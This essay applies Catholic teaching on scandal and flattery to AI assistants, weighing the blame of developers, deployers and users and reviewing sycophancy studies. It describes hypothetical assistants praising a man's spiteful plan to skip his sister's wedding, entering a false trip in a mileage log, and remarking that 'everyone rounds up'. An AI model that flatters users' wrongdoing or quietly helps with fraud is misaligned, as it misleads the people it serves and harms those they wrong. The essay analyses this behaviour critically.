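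Some developers write down the character they want their models to have. According to Catholic World Report, Anthropic has a "constitution" for Claude and acknowledges that it shapes the model's training and behaviour. The company does not write Claude's individual sentences, but it could hardly deny influencing what kind of sentences Claude writes.

In paragraph 111, Leo XIV compares developers to artists and writers, who must consider the values that their works convey. The comparison is loose, because a novelist chooses every word. A developer is more like a magazine editor, who hires the writers, sets the style and may read only some of the articles before they appear. If the magazine regularly made fun of honest people, readers would rightly blame the editor, even for articles he had not read.

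Guilt is also hard to assign in a large company. Scherz and Green report the theologian Romano Guardini's view that modern social systems have become so big that people never see the effects of their decisions. Actions then seem to have no agent. At an AI company, one team might set the target for returning users, another might see worrying test results, and a manager who knew about neither might approve the release. Perhaps none of them knew enough to be guilty of a grave sin.

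To prevent this, Leo XIV calls in paragraph 105 for clear responsibility at every stage, from those who design AI to those who rely on it for decisions. People should be able to find out who must justify a decision, monitor it and remedy any harm. A chief executive may be accountable in this way for an AI's reply without being guilty of sin. But if he knowingly let the company keep bad news from anyone who could act on it, he is guilty of that omission.

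### The deployer

A deployer usually cannot retrain the model, but it chooses which model to use, writes the product's instructions and knows its customers. Suppose the woman used a letter-writing app whose maker had licensed a model from another company. By default, the model would have flagged the claim as false. But the app's manager had instructed it to stay upbeat and never lecture anyone, because he wanted fewer complaints.

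He did not intend fraud either, but he could expect some customers to ask for false letters, and his instruction removed a warning that might have stopped them. He is more to blame for the cheerful remark than the developer is. If the developer had sold him a flattering model and assured him it was honest, the developer would bear more of the blame.

A deployer that discovers replies that normalize wrongdoing can change the model's instructions, add a filter or complain to the developer. If none of this works, it can stop offering the product. The Vatican assigns responsibility to those who "manage, and oversee" AI systems as well as to those who develop them. So a manager who can't repair the model may still be guilty of continuing to sell it.

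### The user

A user who reads a bad reply is normally the person in danger of taking scandal, but he may have created much of that danger himself. Suppose a man spends an evening arguing an assistant out of its objections until it agrees that padding a claim is fine. Aquinas writes in article 6 that the active scandal behind a person's fall is sometimes in that person, "because, to wit, he scandalizes himself". The man's persistence gives the company a defence that it lacks against the woman, who simply asked. That defence is weaker if the company knew that one friendly sentence would have been enough to get the assistant to agree.

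Users also have a duty to avoid some occasions of sin. The theologian de Lugo, quoted in the Catholic Encyclopedia, calls an occasion "proximate" when people of similar character mostly fall into mortal sin in it, or when a particular person's experience shows that he does. Other occasions are remote, and nobody has to avoid them. For most people, an AI assistant is presumably a remote occasion. For a student who has cheated on every assignment he did with the chat window open, it may well be proximate, and he should close it if he can.

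A user can also give scandal to others. Suppose the woman posts her false claim on a forum as a model for other people. She has read the letter, chosen to publish it and could easily have kept it to herself, so her responsibility is clearer than that of anyone at either company. She would be just as responsible if she had copied the letter from a book instead of having a machine write it. The Vatican holds that people who use AI for a task and follow its results are responsible for the power they have delegated.

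The scandal is direct if she wants other people to pad their claims, and indirect if she only wants to show off a clever letter. A journalist who published the same letter to expose the assistant would not give scandal, because he would be presenting it as a wrong. In a fourth case, a user sets up a program that automatically posts an assistant's replies. He may not know what it has posted, but he chose to let it post replies he hadn't read, and his guilt depends on what he could have expected the assistant to produce.

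The woman's guilt would not excuse the people at the two companies, who remain responsible for how they trained and configured the assistant.

### Repairing the harm

What a person owes after giving scandal depends partly on which virtues he has violated. Alphonsus Liguori held that even indirect scandal violates both charity and the virtue that the other person breaks. The Catholic Encyclopedia accepts this only for direct scandal, because it holds that wanting someone else to violate a virtue is itself a violation of that virtue. Someone who gives indirect scandal does not want the other person to violate the virtue, so this reason does not apply to him.

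In Alphonsus's view, the executives who released the flattering assistant sinned against justice when they led the woman towards fraud, and against chastity if the assistant encouraged another user to commit adultery. In the encyclopedia's view, they sinned only against charity in both cases. The difference matters in confession because Catholics must confess mortal sins by kind, so if Alphonsus is right, an executive might have to name kinds of sin that he had never thought about.

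The Catholic Encyclopedia's objection about restitution is not decisive, because a defender of Alphonsus could reply that restitution requires more than an offence against justice. Perhaps only someone who effectively caused the loss must repay it, and an occasion is not a sufficient cause. The encyclopedia's second argument, that nobody has ever proved that indirect scandal contains this extra wrong, is harder to answer because Alphonsus's side must prove that it does.

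Moralists have long classified scandal in different ways. The Jesuit Castro Palao, in *Operis Moralis, De Virtvtibvs, Et Vitiis Contrariis* (1669), treats it as contrary to charity. Sporer, in *Theologiae Moralis Super Decalogum Seu Decem Dei Praecepta* (1713 edition), includes it in a treatise on offences against justice and the restitution due for them. The treatise covers injuries to a neighbour's soul as well as to his body, reputation and property. If scandal injures the soul, the woman is the injured person, and she would have her own claim, separate from the insurer's.

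*Moral Theology* (McHugh and Callan, 1958), an American manual, places the duty to repair scandal under charity and the duty to make restitution for cooperating in injustice under justice. In the woman's case, anyone guilty of the cheerful remark therefore owes something to her, while any debt to the insurer would have to come from writing the false claim. A human clerk who wrote it for her would probably owe that debt. The executives' debt is harder to establish. They did not share her intention, so they were at most material cooperators, and they did not know that this particular letter existed.

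They cannot make amends to the woman with money alone. In *Living a Christian Life*, Grisez asks people to support one another against temptation and to help repair what sin has done. He means this as a general duty, but it presumably applies more strongly to someone who helped cause the sin. A friend who had talked the woman into the fraud could admit to her that he was wrong and urge her to correct the claim. If she had posted the letter on a forum, she could take it down and explain why to the people who had read it.

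A company may find this harder, because it may have deleted the conversations or promised not to read them. It can change the assistant so that the next person who asks for a false claim gets an honest answer, but this would do nothing for the woman, who may still believe that everyone pads a claim. To reach her, the company would have to tell its users what kinds of bad advice the assistant had been giving, as a carmaker tells drivers about faulty brakes.

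## Flattery of bad intentions

Suppose a man tells an AI assistant that his sister let their parents find out about his debts. He has decided to miss her wedding and not tell her until that morning, so that it will hurt. The assistant replies that he is brave to set a boundary and that his sister had it coming. Unlike the false insurance letter, this reply gives him no practical help, and he needs none. If it leads him into sin, it does so only by praising him.

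### Aquinas on flattery

Aquinas discusses flattery in II-II, q. 115 of the *Summa* (New Advent, *Question 115. Flattery*). He starts from the virtue of affability, the friendliness that makes people pleasant to live with. An affable person tries to please others but "does not fear to displease" them when this would secure some good or prevent some evil. Someone who always tries to please goes too far. Following Aristotle, Aquinas calls him complaisant if he only wants to please, and a flatterer or "adulator" if he hopes to gain by it. An assistant that agrees with everyone behaves like the complaisant man, while a company that makes it agreeable in order to sell subscriptions is closer to the adulator.

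Aquinas considers it part of friendship to praise someone to console him or encourage him in something good. Praise becomes flattery when its object is evil or uncertain, or when it is likely to make the person vain. Praising the wedding plan is flattery because the plan is spiteful. Even if the man had hidden his motive, the praise would have been rash, because the assistant had heard only his side of the quarrel.

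Most flattery is a venial sin. Aquinas cites a sermon he attributes to Augustine that lists flattering a superior among the slight sins. But flattery is mortal if the flatterer means to deceive someone and so injure him. It can also be mortal if the praise becomes an occasion of sin, even when the flatterer did not intend this. Here Aquinas refers the reader to his tests for scandal, which depend on whether the flatterer gave the occasion or the other person merely took it, and on how serious the fall was.

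Praising another person's sin is also a mortal sin, according to Aquinas, because the flatterer speaks against God's justice, which is contrary to the love of God, and encourages his neighbour to sin, which is contrary to the love of neighbour. Flattering a bad singer leaves him with a wrong opinion of his voice, but praising someone's cruelty may remove the only thing holding him back, his own sense that it was wrong. Aquinas quotes an old commentary which says that false praise "softens the mind by depriving it of the rigidity of truth".

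Another commentary claims that the flatterer's tongue does more harm than the persecutor's sword. Aquinas partly agrees, because this kind of flattery harms spiritual goods, which matter more than bodily ones. But he argues that flattery alone cannot cause another person to sin, whereas a sword is enough to kill.

Aquinas does not say here whether praising a small sin is as bad as praising a great one. When he discusses scandal, he holds that trying to lead someone into a venial sin is usually venial, so the same presumably applies to praising one.

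### Adulation in the Catechism

Paragraph 2480 of the Catechism forbids every word or attitude that, by flattery, adulation or complaisance, "encourages and confirms another in malicious acts and perverse conduct". Adulation, which is false or excessive praise, is a grave fault if it makes the speaker an accomplice in another's vices or grave sins. It is a venial sin when it "only seeks to be agreeable", or when the speaker only wants to avoid harm, meet a need or gain a legitimate advantage.

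An AI company's wish to make its assistant agreeable and earn legitimate profits doesn't always make the assistant's flattery a venial matter, because the word "only" limits the venial motives. Aquinas applies a similar list to flattery that is not otherwise contrary to charity. A company that wants to please its users may be guilty of little when its assistant overpraises a poem, but the same motive doesn't make it a slight matter to praise a man's revenge.

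The paragraph also rejects the most natural excuse for the maker of a helpful product: "Neither the desire to be of service nor friendship justifies duplicitous speech." The company could reply that duplicity requires a speaker who believes something else, and that a model believes nothing. This is a fair point about the model, but it is a weaker defense of people who train a model to praise plans whatever their merit, because they know that the praise is worthless and that users will take it seriously. The opening prohibition also covers any flattering word that confirms someone in wrongdoing, and it does not mention what the speaker believes.

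### The man who was going to do it anyway

The man had his plan before he opened the app, but the Catholic Encyclopedia does not accept that as a defence. It says a person who induces another to sin gives scandal even if the other is "habitually or at the time disposed to commit it". For example, buying a drunkard a drink is scandal even if he drinks every night.

That rule is about someone who directly induces a sin, for example by asking for it, but the assistant suggested nothing and only approved. A second rule in the encyclopedia fits better. It says that a person who does not push anyone towards a sin still gives scandal if he does something evil in itself that will be an occasion of sin. On Aquinas's account, praising a sin is evil in itself. The Catechism's word "confirms" also implies that the listener has already turned toward wrongdoing.

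A man can be disposed to a sin without having decided to commit it. He is typing on Tuesday and the wedding is on Saturday, so he has four days to change his mind. Praise may even be more dangerous for someone already disposed to the sin, because a man with no wish to hurt his sister would find the reply absurd.

If he had truly decided, then by Grisez's reasoning nobody could lead him into this sin, and approving of it would be cooperation rather than scandal. But the approval could still lead him into other sins. After the wedding, he could apologize or keep insisting that she deserved it. Praise for a wrong already done can make the wrongdoer slower to put it right, and experimenters have tested this effect more directly than any other.

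### How often assistants approve

The main study of the subject is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (*Science*, March 2026). They tested 11 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users too much. Earlier researchers had mostly checked whether a model would agree with a false statement of fact. Cheng and colleagues counted how often the models approved of what users had done or planned to do, and used another language model to classify the replies. Overall, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

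They used three collections of messages. The first held 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, where human advisers had endorsed the person's action 39% of the time. The models did so 48% more often. The chart shows this figure as a difference from the human rate, so the 48% is probably in percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%.

The second collection came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts in which the community had decided against the writer. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51% of them. The Decoder describes one post whose writer had hung rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean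 up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

The third collection held 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work and submitting it. Of the models' replies that explicitly approved or disapproved, 47% approved. For the median model, only 1,432 statements drew such a reply, so a typical model openly endorsed roughly a tenth of the collection. Some of the other replies may also have encouraged the user. When Cheng and colleagues showed people neutral replies, many read them as approval.

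Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the comparison with humans in a letter to Science, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Popular forum comments may be a poor guide to how people talk face to face, where "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically" (Meng, quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). A friend talking to the man in person might well have told him that his sister had it coming. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues concede that no single human baseline is right, because people use the same AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral judge. They chose strangers with no stake in the quarrel because many users expect an AI to be impartial. They also got similar results with paid online workers as the baseline.

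The dispute matters for measuring sycophancy but has little bearing on the charge of scandal, because if human friends praise revenge as often as chatbots do, then those friends often give scandal too.

### Newer chatbots

The 11 models included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, which newer systems have long since overtaken. In April and May 2026, Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested four later chatbots, sending the same messages through the API and the public websites. In one test, they told each of 1,000 Reddit quarrels from both sides and had the chatbot say only whether the narrator was in the wrong. The table shows how often the chatbots cleared both parties to the same quarrel.

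| Chatbot | Programmers' interface | Public website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Some of these quarrels may have had no guilty party, and the chatbots had no way to say so. But that would be equally true on the public website and in the programmers' interface, so it can't explain why three of the four chatbots cleared both parties about twice as often on the website. The fourth, DeepSeek, showed a strong difference in the opposite direction. The companies may add instructions on the website that make the assistant warmer, although Klem and Peters could not tell which feature was responsible. Because most researchers use the programmers' interface, they may be underestimating how often chatbots clear both parties when the public uses them.

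Klem and Peters also measured softer forms of sycophancy, such as accepting the user's account of a situation without question. These results are less reliable because the automated judge that scored the replies often disagreed with human readers. In one sample, the judge marked 53% of replies as uncritically accepting, while two human readers marked 31% and 36%.

Flattery is less common in real conversations than in collections of quarrels. Anthropic sampled a million conversations with its Claude models from March and April 2026 and picked out those in which people asked for personal guidance. According to the results quoted in Willison (2026), a programmer's weblog, an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic then trained a newer model, Opus 4.7, on data about relationship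 guidance, and found half as much sycophancy in that area as in Opus 4.6. A developer that looks for sycophancy can therefore reduce it, and one that knows this and does nothing has a weaker excuse.

### What flattery does to the person flattered

A high rate of approval bears on the first premise, that the output is wrong. The second premise, that it is the kind of output that leads people to act in a certain way, needs evidence about its readers. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from Reddit in which the community had blamed the writer, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with an AI in an eight-round live chat. Afterwards, all participants rated on seven-point scales how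 far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologize, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

| Experiment | People | Also varied | Felt more in the right | Less willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First imagined quarrel (2a) | 804 | Warm or machine-like tone | 62% | 28% |
| Second imagined quarrel (2b) | 801 | Label: from a human or from an AI | 43% | 21% |
| Real quarrel, live chat (3) | 800 | Nothing | 25% | 10% |

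The percentages compare people who got approving replies with people who got disapproving ones. The effect was smallest in the live chat, the most realistic of the three, where approval lowered the willingness to make amends by about half a point on the seven-point scale.

Participants trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but the label did not significantly change how much the reply swayed them. So telling the man that he is talking to a machine would probably not protect him. Flattery had more effect on people who thought their adviser was objective, and participants often called the flattering AI "fair" or "honest". The man would more easily recognize bias in an enemy of his sister who took his side.

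All these outcomes are feelings and intentions, and nobody checked whether participants later apologized to anyone. The closest measure of behavior was a letter participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel. In it, 75% of those who had read disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approving ones. Scandal does not require that anyone actually sin, so this gap weakens the charge of scandal less than it would weaken a claim for damages.

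Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) raise a more serious objection in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, which is that Cheng and colleagues compared flattering replies with disapproving ones but never with no reply at all. Perhaps flattery had no effect and criticism made people humbler. If so, the flattering reply would have failed to correct the man but would not have made him more inclined to take revenge. It could then be scandal only by omission, and only if there was a duty to correct him.

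*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) gives the objection some support. In one experiment, 1,099 people discussed conflicts with either a flattering AI or a neutral one, whose replies had gone through a second step to remove any approval. After a single conversation, those who had used the flattering AI were no more inclined to blame the other person and no worse at seeing that person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, so both results can be right. Still, part of the gap in the table may well come from the good effect of honest criticism.

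Conlon and Schwardmann ran an experiment with the missing comparison. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and paying into a common fund. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot first. The chatbot was sycophantic by their measures, offering 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet on average it moved people away from their first leaning, and the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the gap would grow. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to flatter more, the moderating effect weakened, but people still ended up no more extreme than those who decided alone.

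Their explanation is that the chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery. That is a good defence of consulting chatbots in general, but it helps less with the wedding, because the assistant gave the man no information that might have changed his mind. He also has a grievance to defend, unlike a participant leaning towards a cautious investment. And the doctrine applies to particular words or deeds, so good advice to a thousand investors would not excuse praise for one man's spite. The experiment does show that we can't conclude an assistant makes people worse just because it is sycophantic.

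Ibrahim and colleagues also ran the longest trial so far. Over three weeks, 1,364 Americans either used no AI or held 12 conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging one, on subjects such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. The flattering AI gave more self-centred advice than the others, and its users reported stronger intentions to follow that advice. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people than the neutral group was (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with others as before.

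Dissatisfaction with one's friends is not a sin, and the trial found no loss of intellectual humility. But the man may stop asking his friends and relatives, who are the people most likely to tell him that his plan is cruel. Father Michael Baggot described this danger for people with delusions in an address reported by Catholic News Agency. He said it can be "a moment of grace" when relatives point out the flaws in someone's ideas, but the person may instead decide that the relatives are ill-informed or hostile and prefer the more supportive machine.

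### Whether refusing to apologize is a sin

The third premise requires a sin, and the reluctance to make amends that Cheng and colleagues measured may not be one. If an apology is good but not obligatory, like the additional prayers in the Catholic Encyclopedia's example, an assistant that talks a man out of it has not led him into sin.

In the Sermon on the Mount, Jesus tells a worshipper who remembers that his brother has something against him to leave his gift at the altar and first be reconciled. Grisez describes a general duty to help repair what sin has done, which presumably binds the sinner first. If a man deliberately hurts his sister, he owes her amends, and refusing to make them would be a further wrong. He would usually begin with an apology, though he might make amends in some other way.

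Many Reddit quarrels are about less serious matters. The forum's verdict means that strangers thought someone had behaved badly, which covers bad manners, thoughtlessness and leaving rubbish in trees as well as cruelty. Refusing to apologize for a slight fault is presumably a slight sin or none, and if the community was wrong and the writer did nothing wrong, there is nothing to repair. The experiments do not sort the quarrels by gravity, so they cannot show how much of the drop in willingness to make amends involved amends that people owed. Someone whose score drops from six to five may also still apologize.

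If the assistant has convinced the man that he did nothing wrong, and he sincerely believes it, he may not be guilty when he refuses to apologize, because he does not know that he should. Moralists call this a material sin, a wrong act without the guilt of a formal sin. The Catholic Encyclopedia counts inducing someone to a material sin as scandal too, at least when the inducement is direct. It reasons that nobody may exploit another person's ignorance to get him to do what is forbidden, and it ascribes the sin to whoever tries to bring it about. A flatterer who creates the ignorance himself is hardly in a better position.

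The experiments therefore match the doctrine best when the wrong is real and serious, the assistant approves of it, and the user would otherwise have tried to put it right. The live chats probably included some such cases, because people brought their own quarrels to them, but nobody knows how many.

### Why assistants flatter

The usual explanation is that developers train assistants on human approval during the feedback stage of post-training. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the developer trains the assistant to produce answers that it scores highly. If people prefer agreement even slightly, the reward model learns this, and training on many examples can turn the slight preference into a habit of flattery, even if nobody at the company wants that. Baggot likewise says that users enjoy answers that agree with them and that their positive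 feedback trains the system to agree.

Experiments confirm that people like flattery from AI. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' studies rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to return to the same adviser. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled AIs on a personal problem, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them and was easy to talk to. People may like flattery only up to a point, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants enjoyed an extra-flattering chatbot less than the ordinary one and found it less useful.

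In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT "dangerously" sycophantic, in the words of a BBC headline that Cheng and colleagues cite. The imaginary executives read the tests and kept the flattering version, so OpenAI acted better than they did. After that episode, ignorance is a poor excuse for any developer that has released a flattering assistant.

Approval may not be the main cause, however. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests of sycophancy on three small models, using the copies that developers had published after each stage of training. Models trained only on raw text and example answers already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after training on preferences. Training on preferences raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The example answers had a larger effect on the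 test closest to flattery of a user's conduct. Training on them raised the score of one model, OLMo 3, from 52.9% to 83.9%, and training on preferences then added four points.

Large commercial models may differ, and this is hard to check because their developers do not usually publish the intermediate copies that such a test requires. If the result does hold for them, some of the blame shifts from users to developers. A developer who trains on approval can say that users got what they asked for, but this defense does not cover example answers full of flattery, because the developer chose those answers or the people and programs that wrote them. Yang and colleagues similarly conclude that sycophancy may come less from human preferences than from developers' decisions about data.

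### Whether warmth is a kindness

A defender of the assistant could say that the man was hurt and needed sympathy. If the assistant had begun by calling him spiteful, he might have closed the window and gone ahead. On this view, what researchers call sycophancy is often ordinary tact, and a colder assistant would do less good. Similarly, Meng writes in the letter to Science that making an AI less sycophantic could remove some of the apparent empathy that makes people want to use it.

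The objection is right about some of the measurements. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) defines "receptiveness" as showing that one has understood another person's view while remaining free to reject it. Isley and colleagues took human comments telling Reddit writers they were in the wrong and had an AI make them more receptive. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the usual tests scored the rewrites as much more sycophantic. When 200 people compared original replies with receptive versions, they preferred the receptive ones and thought the writer would be more likely to listen to them. This held even among participants who agreed the writer was in the wrong.

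*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which presents a questionnaire for rating AI replies, reports that people tend to like one part of sycophancy, excitement, but not another, obsequiousness, and that sycophancy as a whole overlaps with empathy. So a chatbot with a high score for "validation" may only be telling people that their feelings are natural, which Aquinas would allow as consolation. This objection is weaker against tests that count verdicts, such as how often a chatbot tells both sides of a quarrel that they did nothing wrong.

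It also fails as a defence of the praise, because an assistant can be warm without approving. In the first of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a friendly tone had no significant effect on how much people felt they were in the right or on their willingness to make amends, whereas approval had an effect whether the tone was warm or flat. Isley and colleagues found that three recent models, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, judged a quarrel about equally harshly whether they heard it from the user's side or from a neutral narrator. GPT-5.6 Terra was also highly receptive. Klem and Peters's results were less favourable, though they tested older models in a different way.

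Warmth can still turn into flattery if a developer is careless. When Isley and colleagues simply told Claude and Gemini to be more receptive, both models shifted their verdicts towards the user. The verdicts did not shift when each model first wrote its answer and then revised only how it was expressed. Isley and colleagues also cite research in which training models to be warmer made them more likely to affirm users' false beliefs. A developer who asks for a kinder assistant therefore has to check that its judgments have not changed along with its tone.

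Cheng complains that AI advice by default "does not tell people that they're wrong nor give them 'tough love'" (Stanford University, 2026). The assistant could have corrected the man gently. It could have told him that his sister had betrayed a confidence and that he had every reason to be angry, then said that waiting until the morning of the wedding was a way of hurting her, and asked whether he would be glad of it in a year. Aquinas's affable man would have said this, even though it might have been less pleasant to hear than praise.

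## Casual help and cynical talk that make a wrong look ordinary

An assistant can encourage a wrong without praising anyone. Paul dealt with a similar problem in Corinth, where some Christians dined in pagan temples on meat sacrificed to idols. They reasoned that an idol is nothing, so the meat was ordinary. In 1 Corinthians 8, Paul accepts this reasoning but objects to the dinners, because a convert who still thinks of such meals as worship may see a better-informed Christian at the table and feel bold enough to join in, even though he believes it is wrong.

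Aquinas gives this meal as his example of an act that only looks evil. Eating the meat with no evil intention is not a sin, but eating it in a temple has "a semblance of worshipping the idol". Aquinas thinks a diner who persists acts against charity. The onlooker infers approval from how comfortably the diner eats, though the diner has not recommended idol worship or even spoken.

Suppose a salesman tells an AI assistant to add a trip he never made to his mileage log so that his employer will pay him for it. The assistant asks how far it was, enters the trip and updates the total. A human clerk who did this would be helping with a fraud, so the help would be wrong whatever it looked like. Paul's case is closer to help that is normally harmless. If the salesman says he is going to invent a trip and then asks how to add a row to a spreadsheet, he needs the same instructions as anyone else.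 But if the assistant gives them without comment, they may look like approval.

The diner in Corinth also had a reason that the onlooker could not see: he did not believe in the idol. Likewise, the salesman sees only that the assistant helped, though its developer may have had a good reason for training it not to comment on requests. Most questions about mileage logs probably come from honest people who would resent a lecture.

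### Whether help looks like approval

Two experiments with robots suggest that people read willingness to help as approval. Jackson and Williams, in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, showed 58 Americans videos of a person giving orders to Pepper, a humanoid robot. For half of them, the person told the robot to knock over a computer, and the robot asked whether to knock over the left one or the right one. The others saw the same exchange about inspecting a computer. Before and after this video, everyone rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer. The first ratings averaged about 2 on a seven-point scale, close to "completely impermissible". Ratings then rose by about one standard deviation more in the group that saw the robot ask which computer to knock over than in the other group, a large effect.

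The robot had not agreed to do anything, but people normally ask only for information they need, and someone who meant to refuse would not need to know which computer to knock over. Robot software of the time often asked for clarification before checking whether an order was permissible, so a robot that would have refused to knock over either computer could still sound willing. The salesman may likewise conclude that an assistant is willing to help when it asks him "How far was it?"

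Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the order itself might have made the act seem more acceptable. They addressed this in a later experiment with 80 people, reported in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020). This time every participant saw a person claim to deserve a bonus and ask the robot to steal the cash box. The robot either asked which of two cash boxes to steal or said it could not steal either one, because stealing was forbidden. People who heard the question rated the theft as more permissible than people who heard the refusal. But no group saw the request without a reply, so perhaps the question had no effect and the refusal made theft look worse.

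Both experiments bear on the second premise, that an output tends to lead people to act in a certain way, but they show only a first step, because participants judged what the robot might do and had no chance to steal anything themselves. Jackson and Williams also wonder whether some viewers decided that the computers were unimportant, or that the robot's creator had a good reason for letting it knock them over. A viewer who thought there was a good reason would be reasoning much like the convert in Corinth, who assumes that a better-informed Christian knows what he is doing.

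### Tone, silence and attitude

An output can make a wrong seem normal through its tone, its silence about the wrong, or the attitude it presents as usual. For example, while adding the false trip, the assistant might joke about free money, make no comment, or remark that everyone rounds up.

The joke treats the fraud as a bit of fun, so if the salesman was uneasy, he may now feel foolish for it. It also makes no claim that he could check or dispute. The Catholic Encyclopedia says that people give scandal by immoral conversation and songs when they foresee that these will move listeners to sin, and such talk presumably works partly through its tone. A light tone is harmless when the subject is innocent, and an assistant could be just as cheerful about logging the trips he really made.

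When an assistant enters a false trip in an expense claim without comment, it makes the entry look like routine office work. Silence alone is not scandal, but here the assistant also helps make the false claim. The entry would look less routine if the assistant wrote, "Your employer would be paying for a journey you didn't make."

"Everyone rounds up" implies both that people commonly pad their logs and that they find it acceptable. Psychologists call these beliefs descriptive and injunctive norms. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), which compares AI agents with people, summarizes research showing that people tend to do what they see others in their group do, and that they keep a rule less reliably after seeing someone break it with approval. The salesman hasn't seen anyone pad a log, but he has now heard that people do it and that nobody minds.

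The claim about how common padding is might be true, and an auditor who asks how much fraud to expect should get an accurate answer, however discouraging. But it would be scandal for the assistant to use the same figure to reassure a man about to sign a false log. An invented figure would also be unfair to the salesmen who keep honest logs.

### Whether a machine can set a bad example

Aquinas lists example among the ways one person moves another to sin. But an assistant cannot set an example by padding its own mileage log, getting drunk or committing adultery. It comes closest to setting one when it lies, because it then makes the same kind of false statement that the user would.

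We also tend to follow the example of people who seem like us or better than us. The convert in Corinth follows a Christian who knows more than he does. Aquinas discusses a similar case, that of the apostle Peter, who stopped eating with gentile converts to avoid offending Jewish Christians. Paul asked him how he could "compel" the gentiles to live as Jews. Peter had only changed whom he ate with, and nobody would have accused an obscure Christian of compelling anyone by doing that. Aquinas thinks Peter's fault was too slight to give others sufficient ground for scandal, but he accepts that the converts took scandal from it.

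By this reasoning a chatbot should be a poor example. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) notes that, on matters of judgment, people prefer advisers who resemble them, and a chatbot is less like us than any stranger. The researchers tested whether this makes its moral advice less influential. Their 1,269 participants read advice that ChatGPT had produced, labelled as coming from either ChatGPT or "a moral advisor". They then considered whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway tram that would otherwise kill five people.

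When the advice gave reasons and was attributed to ChatGPT, 70% of those advised to push thought pushing was right, compared with 27% of those advised against it. When it was attributed to the moral adviser, the figures were 75% and 18%. Participants gave ChatGPT less moral authority than the supposed adviser, but its advice influenced them about as much. Removing the reasons made no significant difference. Krügel and colleagues think that people facing a dilemma welcome any advice that gets them out of it.

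This is evidence that a chatbot can lead people, but only in their judgments about an imaginary case. The salesman is not in a dilemma, because he already knows that his employer does not owe him for the trip. The experiment shows that a chatbot can influence people despite its low moral standing, but not that it could influence him.

An assistant that says "everyone rounds up" may act more as a witness to what people do than as an example. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) consider whether people might trust AI more than a single human adviser about what others do, because it learns from text by many people. They also consider the opposite possibility, that human advice is a better sign of human norms. A colleague who says that everyone rounds up is presumably talking about the office, but the salesman may take the same words from an assistant as a report on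 people in general.

### Fiction and recommendation

Assistants also write stories, and stories need characters who do wrong. If a character in a crime novel says that everyone pads their expenses, the assistant has depicted an attitude without recommending it. The Bible tells how David committed adultery and had the woman's husband killed, but readers don't take the story as advice. Whether a story makes wrongdoing look ordinary depends on what the whole work encourages the reader to admire or do, so a novel can have a fraudster as its funniest character and still make fraud look shabby.

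Catholic moralists do not excuse a work just because it is fiction. The Catholic Encyclopedia lists indecent writings as a cause of scandal when their authors foresee that readers will be "impelled to sin", which it regards as the usual result. This makes most sense when the depiction itself tempts the reader. A pornographic story can arouse its readers even if the narrator disapproves of everyone in it, but few people are tempted to commit fraud just by reading that a salesman did.

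Fiction can also be a pretext. Suppose the salesman asks for a scene in which an experienced employee teaches a trainee to fake a mileage log that would pass the checks at the salesman's own company. If the scene includes the real checks and a method that works, the assistant has given him instructions he can follow, even though they appear in a story.

Role-play is harder to judge because the character talks to the user. Suppose the assistant plays a charming thief in a game with the salesman. When the thief boasts about robbing a casino, the assistant is depicting vice. If the salesman mentions his real employer and the thief replies that a firm like that deserves to be robbed, the remark is about the salesman's own life. He may enjoy it as part of the game, but it encourages him just as it would in the assistant's usual voice.

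### Advice to lie about a die

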